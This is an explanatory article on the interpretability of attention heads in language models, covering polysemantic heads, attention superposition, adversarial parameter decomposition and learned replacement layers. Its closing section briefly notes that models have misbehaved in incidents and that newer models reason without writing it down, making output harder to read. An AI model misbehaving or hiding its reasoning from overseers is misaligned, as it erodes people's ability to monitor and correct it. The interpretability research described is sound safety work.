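When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. QK attributions had suggested a rule covering 1000 to 1999, because they paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed. That rule is wrong for 13 of the 1,000 years, which neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown. Attributions explain the examples a researcher chooses, so finding where a rule stops requires testing inputs on both sides of the boundary.

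Most heads may be polysemantic. A 2024 forum post describes inspecting all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by hand, using features from sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of each attention layer. The inspectors looked at the ten features each head contributed to most. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so the post suggests that over 90% of heads do at least two things. For example, head 10.2 copied numbers and completed web addresses, and ablating it hurt both tasks much more than ablating other heads in its layer did.

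The 90% figure depends on what counts as one role. All ten features for head 5.10 tracked the topic or setting of a text. The inspectors called the head polysemantic because the settings were unrelated, but they accepted that it could be a general "context" head. They could also have missed a less prominent role by looking at only ten features per head. The result is therefore better evidence that many heads have several roles than that the 14 exceptions have only one.

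The same inspection showed that heads with the same label can behave differently. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row match earlier text. Changing such examples so that only one token matched reduced 5.1's attention to the predicted position from about 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed at about 0.45.

### A role without a testable description

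Luger and colleagues got a different result for the head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku select answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In one, the model was classifying a text's sentiment, and in another it was continuing a dialogue between two speakers. PCA gave one continuous cloud with no separate clusters.

The head's OV circuit always copied content from the position it attended to. Its QK circuit matched positions the model had marked as relevant with positions where the model was about to produce relevant content. But different features were active in each kind of text. For example, the query feature for answering a multiple-choice question never occurred with the key feature for sentiment. So the head could have one general role or many narrow ones with a similar structure.

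Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, so their similarity after the key matrix suggests that the head treats them alike. The same analysis of the line-width head's behaviour with years found only features about years.

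The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, but they are not convinced. The description "it attends to whatever is relevant" is too vague to test, because almost any example can be made to fit it afterwards. A more precise description would let them predict the head's attention on every text in a sample and count the wrong predictions. Without one, they can only say that the few examples they examined look consistent.

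Counting roles is also difficult because a head can prioritize some keys over others. Suppose a head gives keys of type A a score of 6, keys of type B a score of 3 and the first token a score of 0. A gets 95% of the attention when all three are present, and B gets 95% when A is absent. One could describe this as a single rule, "attend to A, or else to B", or as two roles. Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads work this way, because their attributions do not show competition between keys.

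### Polysemantic heads and attention superposition

Researchers first studied polysemanticity in neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons. In attention superposition, the corresponding idea for heads, several heads together perform one function, and each also contributes to other functions.

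Luger and colleagues point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so if it responds to both cats and cars, later layers need other neurons to tell which one was present. But a head can write in many directions. It might write (1, 0) after joining the parts of a year and (0, 1) after finding a line break. A later component that reads only the first number would then get information about years but not line breaks, without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head works like this or also shares its behaviours with other heads.

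An invented pair of heads shows why spreading would be a problem for someone studying one head at a time.

| Input | Head A writes | Head B writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Line break | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 4) |

Together, the heads write only to the first number for years and only to the second for line breaks, but each head alone writes to both numbers for both inputs. Someone who studied only head A would conclude that it mixes the two kinds of information, although later layers receive them separately.

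Bushnaq and colleagues use the term "superposition" only for a layer that performs more computations than it has heads, spreading them across those heads. They would not call this example superposition, because here two heads carry two functions. Finding one function in several heads does not show that the model has too few heads to give each function its own.

### Evidence for attention superposition

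The clearest evidence comes from models built for the purpose. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small attention models that solve several regression problems at once. With two problems and four heads, each problem had its own pair of heads. With three heads, all three contributed to both problems. Training can therefore produce shared heads when there are too few for each problem to have its own pair. This result doesn't show that language models also have too few heads.

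*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that one role may be spread over several heads in a model trained to learn from examples in its prompt. All the heads in one layer seemed to do the same job on average, and their attention to the correct token levelled off at about 0.8. But on individual sequences their attention patterns differed considerably, and their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects.

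*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) argues that a language model probably stores many more kinds of facts than it has heads, so it might use combinations of heads to retrieve them. Researchers often find many heads that seem to do the same thing on a narrow set of prompts, but this could also be simple redundancy. The paper notes that the researchers who proposed attention superposition in 2023 thought they had found a toy example of it, but later decided the example did not quite qualify.

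*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that represents being inside a question that starts with "Which". Several heads in the same layer contributed substantially to it, mostly by moving information from the word "Which". Over 10 million tokens, that word accounted for more than half of the variance in the heads' contribution to the feature, and for over 95% where the feature was strongly active. The evidence shows that the feature depends on several heads, but not whether each head's part would be hard to understand alone.

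*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about 25% of its learned attention units are spread across several of the original heads. These units belong to a separate network trained to replace an attention layer, so the figure is evidence about the original heads only if the replacement divides the computation the same way the model does.

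Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. In May 2026, they wrote that they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. The heads that track line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku work together, but they do not qualify because each is understandable alone. Another convincing case would be a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which appears to have a different role when strongly active.

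Researchers expect heads to be in superposition partly by analogy with neurons, but superposition in neurons is itself now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for muddled neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis about neurons, so it provides little direct evidence about heads, but it weakens the argument by analogy.

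### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition avoids choosing the head as the unit in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which the interpretability company Goodfire released in May 2026. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + remainder

A piece measures how far its input points along v_c, then writes that amount in the direction u_c. The remainder makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. Unlike the singular value decomposition, VPD does not require the directions to be perpendicular and can use more pieces than the rank of the matrix. It selects pieces based on their effect on the model's output.

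The query matrices of all the heads in a layer can be stacked into one large matrix. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the vector u_c for each piece of such a matrix has 768 numbers, 128 for each of six heads. A piece can therefore belong to a single head or extend over all of them, and training determines which.

A matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. VPD looks for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces at a time. A separate network gives every piece a causal importance g at every position in the text. A value of 0 means the piece can be removed there without changing the output, and 1 means it must stay. Training rewards low values, so that most pieces are unimportant most of the time. It also penalises pieces that are important too often, since such a piece may combine several functions.

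To test these values, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r

The number r can be anything from 0 to 1. When g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays intact, while a g of 0 lets the mask take any value from 0 to 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6. Training then uses the KL divergence to compare the masked model's predictions with the original model's. It draws some values of r at random and searches adversarially for others that damage the predictions as much as possible.

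Partial removal matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed every supposedly unimportant piece at once could class both as unimportant. The adversary would remove only one, which shifts the logit by 3, so VPD has to treat both pieces as important.

The same requirement prevents a useless solution in which every training text gets its own piece, like an entry in a lookup table. Such a split would reproduce the model's answers with only the right piece switched on, but VPD also switches on random amounts of the other pieces, which would ruin the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are sparse replacements for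 MLP layers, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

Most of these ideas came from two earlier methods, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, which researchers had applied mainly to toy models. They had also applied the stochastic version, which used random masks without an adversary, to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

### What the pieces do in attention layers

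Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 matrices, not counting the embeddings, into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 pieces were important at each position. The table shows how well the pieces predicted text without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

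| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The loss rises by less than a tenth when the model uses only the pieces marked as important. But late in training, even small improvements take a lot of compute, so those pieces alone only match the loss of a model with much less training.

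The second attention layer used only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, each spread over more than one head. This spread alone is weak evidence that the heads share a function, because a piece could have some weight in a head without affecting what the head does.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly each query piece c interacts with each key piece c′, in each head h and at each distance Δ between the two tokens:

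strength = (‖v_c‖ u_c^h)ᵀ R(Δ) (‖v_c′‖ u_c′^h)

Here u_c^h is the part of the piece that belongs to head h, and R(Δ) is the rotation that the model's rotary positions apply for that distance. The calculation needs almost no text. Reversing the signs of both u_c and v_c leaves a piece unchanged, so the researchers use the piece's average activation on text to choose the signs. They then standardise the results within each head, because each head has its own softmax.

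Suppose a pair has a query part of (3, 0) in one head and (1, 0) in another, a key part of (2, 0) in both, and v vectors of length 1. At distance 0, the strengths are 6 and 2. If the rotation is one radian per token, they fall to 3.2 and 1.1 at distance 1, and to −2.5 and −0.8 at distance 2. The pair makes both heads favour nearby tokens, but it affects the raw scores more in the first head.

In the real model, query piece 316 and key piece 329 followed this pattern in several heads. Query piece 316 was important on 96.7% of tokens, and key piece 329 on 99.8%. Their interaction was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Head 1.1 is the layer's most obvious previous-token head, but this pair also directed other heads' attention towards recent tokens.

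Head 1.1 put only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Part of the rest came from the same query piece interacting with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This pair made heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that differed between heads. Some heads in the layer therefore have several behaviours and share at least one of them with other heads.

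Other pairs were more concentrated. The pair that detects "it" followed by a form of "to be" acted mainly in head 1.3 and less in head 1.5. It was also imprecise, often directing attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The shared previous-token behaviour may let the layer carry more information, because several heads that attend to the same token could collect different parts of what is stored there. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that different heads read from and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. The differences from the random baseline were small, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

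These results come close to what Luger and colleagues were looking for, but probably do not meet their standard. Examining each head alone is enough to see that several of these heads attend to recent tokens. The decomposition also shows that the same small part of the weights is responsible in all of them.

### Testing the pieces by removing and rewriting them

To test the previous-token account, Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query pieces one at a time and measured the heads' average attention. Removing piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

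The comparison is not very demanding, because piece 316 is the largest query piece in the layer and is active almost everywhere. Removing any piece of that size might have had a large effect. Piece 316 also contributes to attention to punctuation, so removing it does not isolate one behaviour. A more specific test removed only the interaction between pieces 316 and 329 from the attention scores on individual prompts. The heads that had attended to recent tokens then stopped doing so. Both tests measured only attention, so they do not show how much the model's predictions depend on the behaviour.

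The team also rewrote a piece of an MLP layer by hand. They chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This directly tests the claim about when the piece is active, because if the claim were wrong, stray letters would have appeared in other text.

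Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with conventional fine-tuning, in which they trained small additions to the same matrix (a method known as LoRA). They measured how much each edit disturbed other predictions. With 947 training examples, fine-tuning disturbed them less than the manual edit did, both near emoticons and in text generally. With 10 examples, it disturbed them less near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this task because a few pieces dealt only with emoticons, so other behaviours may be harder to edit. Nobody has yet reported a comparable edit to one of the attention pieces.

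### How far the decomposition holds

Removing some combinations of the pieces that VPD calls unimportant can greatly change the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging masks, 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. Complete robustness to such searches may be too much to ask, since an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would never occur together in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, but they think their method could achieve considerably more.

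The same problem affects circuits built from the pieces. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six pieces on their own raised this to 0.895. Four of them formed a route through an attention layer that carried gender information from "princess" to "lost". The other two detected the verb "lost" and made a pronoun more likely. When an adversary controlled the other pieces, however, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for a circuit of 150 pieces. The six pieces were enough to produce the answer, but they left out most of what normally suppresses competing answers.

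Individual pieces can also be polysemantic. Some seemed to perform two unrelated computations, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The penalty on frequent use should discourage this, but at least one piece in the "princess" circuit responds both to female names and to apparently unrelated scientific text.

The largest limit is scale, since the model is smaller than GPT-2 small and the attention analysis concentrates on one of its four layers. The team has not yet studied how attention pieces in different layers combine, which would be necessary to understand something like an induction head. VPD can group related pieces into larger components, but only considers pieces that are important at the same position. The query and key pieces of an induction head may never meet this condition, because they act on different tokens.

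### Learned replacements for attention layers

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and train a second network to represent what an attention layer does. According to Luger and colleagues, three of these methods share a basic design. Each learns a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and every unit writes in a single direction. The three methods differ mainly in how they treat attention patterns.

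| Method | Where the attention patterns come from |
|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The original heads, whose combined output the autoencoder then breaks into features |
| Multi-token transcoder | A mixture of the original heads' patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention | New QK circuits, which groups of units share |

All three can in principle handle both polysemantic heads and shared functions. A head with several roles writes in several directions, which become separate units. When a function is spread over several heads, their outputs add up to one direction, so a single unit can represent it, as in the invented example with years and line breaks.

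The design works less well for functions that write in many directions. An induction head can copy any token, and each token needs its own direction, so the design splits one simple rule into many units. The attention patterns also remain hard to interpret, because the QK circuits that produce them still compare many directions at once.

VPD describes both circuits using the model's own weights, so researchers can test an explanation by editing the model, whereas a trained replacement might compute the same output in a different way. But VPD's pieces also have rank one, so it too may divide a broad copying rule into many parts. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention functions cannot be reduced to simple pieces. They suggest applying the replacement methods to a few early heads that are already well understood. The line-width head would be a good candidate, since a successful method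 should produce three units or groups of units that together reproduce its output.

### Who will continue this work

Anthropic's interpretability team, which built HeadVis, has moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The team changed its priorities partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. It also needs to find out why models have misbehaved in particular incidents.

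Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. The team includes several of the researchers who worked on patching and copy suppression.

Two groups that produced many of the existing full accounts of single heads will therefore probably work on them less. Progress on the open problems, such as confirming a case of attention superposition or applying VPD to a larger model, will depend more on companies like Goodfire, universities and independent researchers. They can build on the public code for HeadVis and VPD. Safety teams may still study heads when they investigate an incident, but they will often need to know only whether a head carried a certain signal on the prompts in question, not what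 it does on all text.
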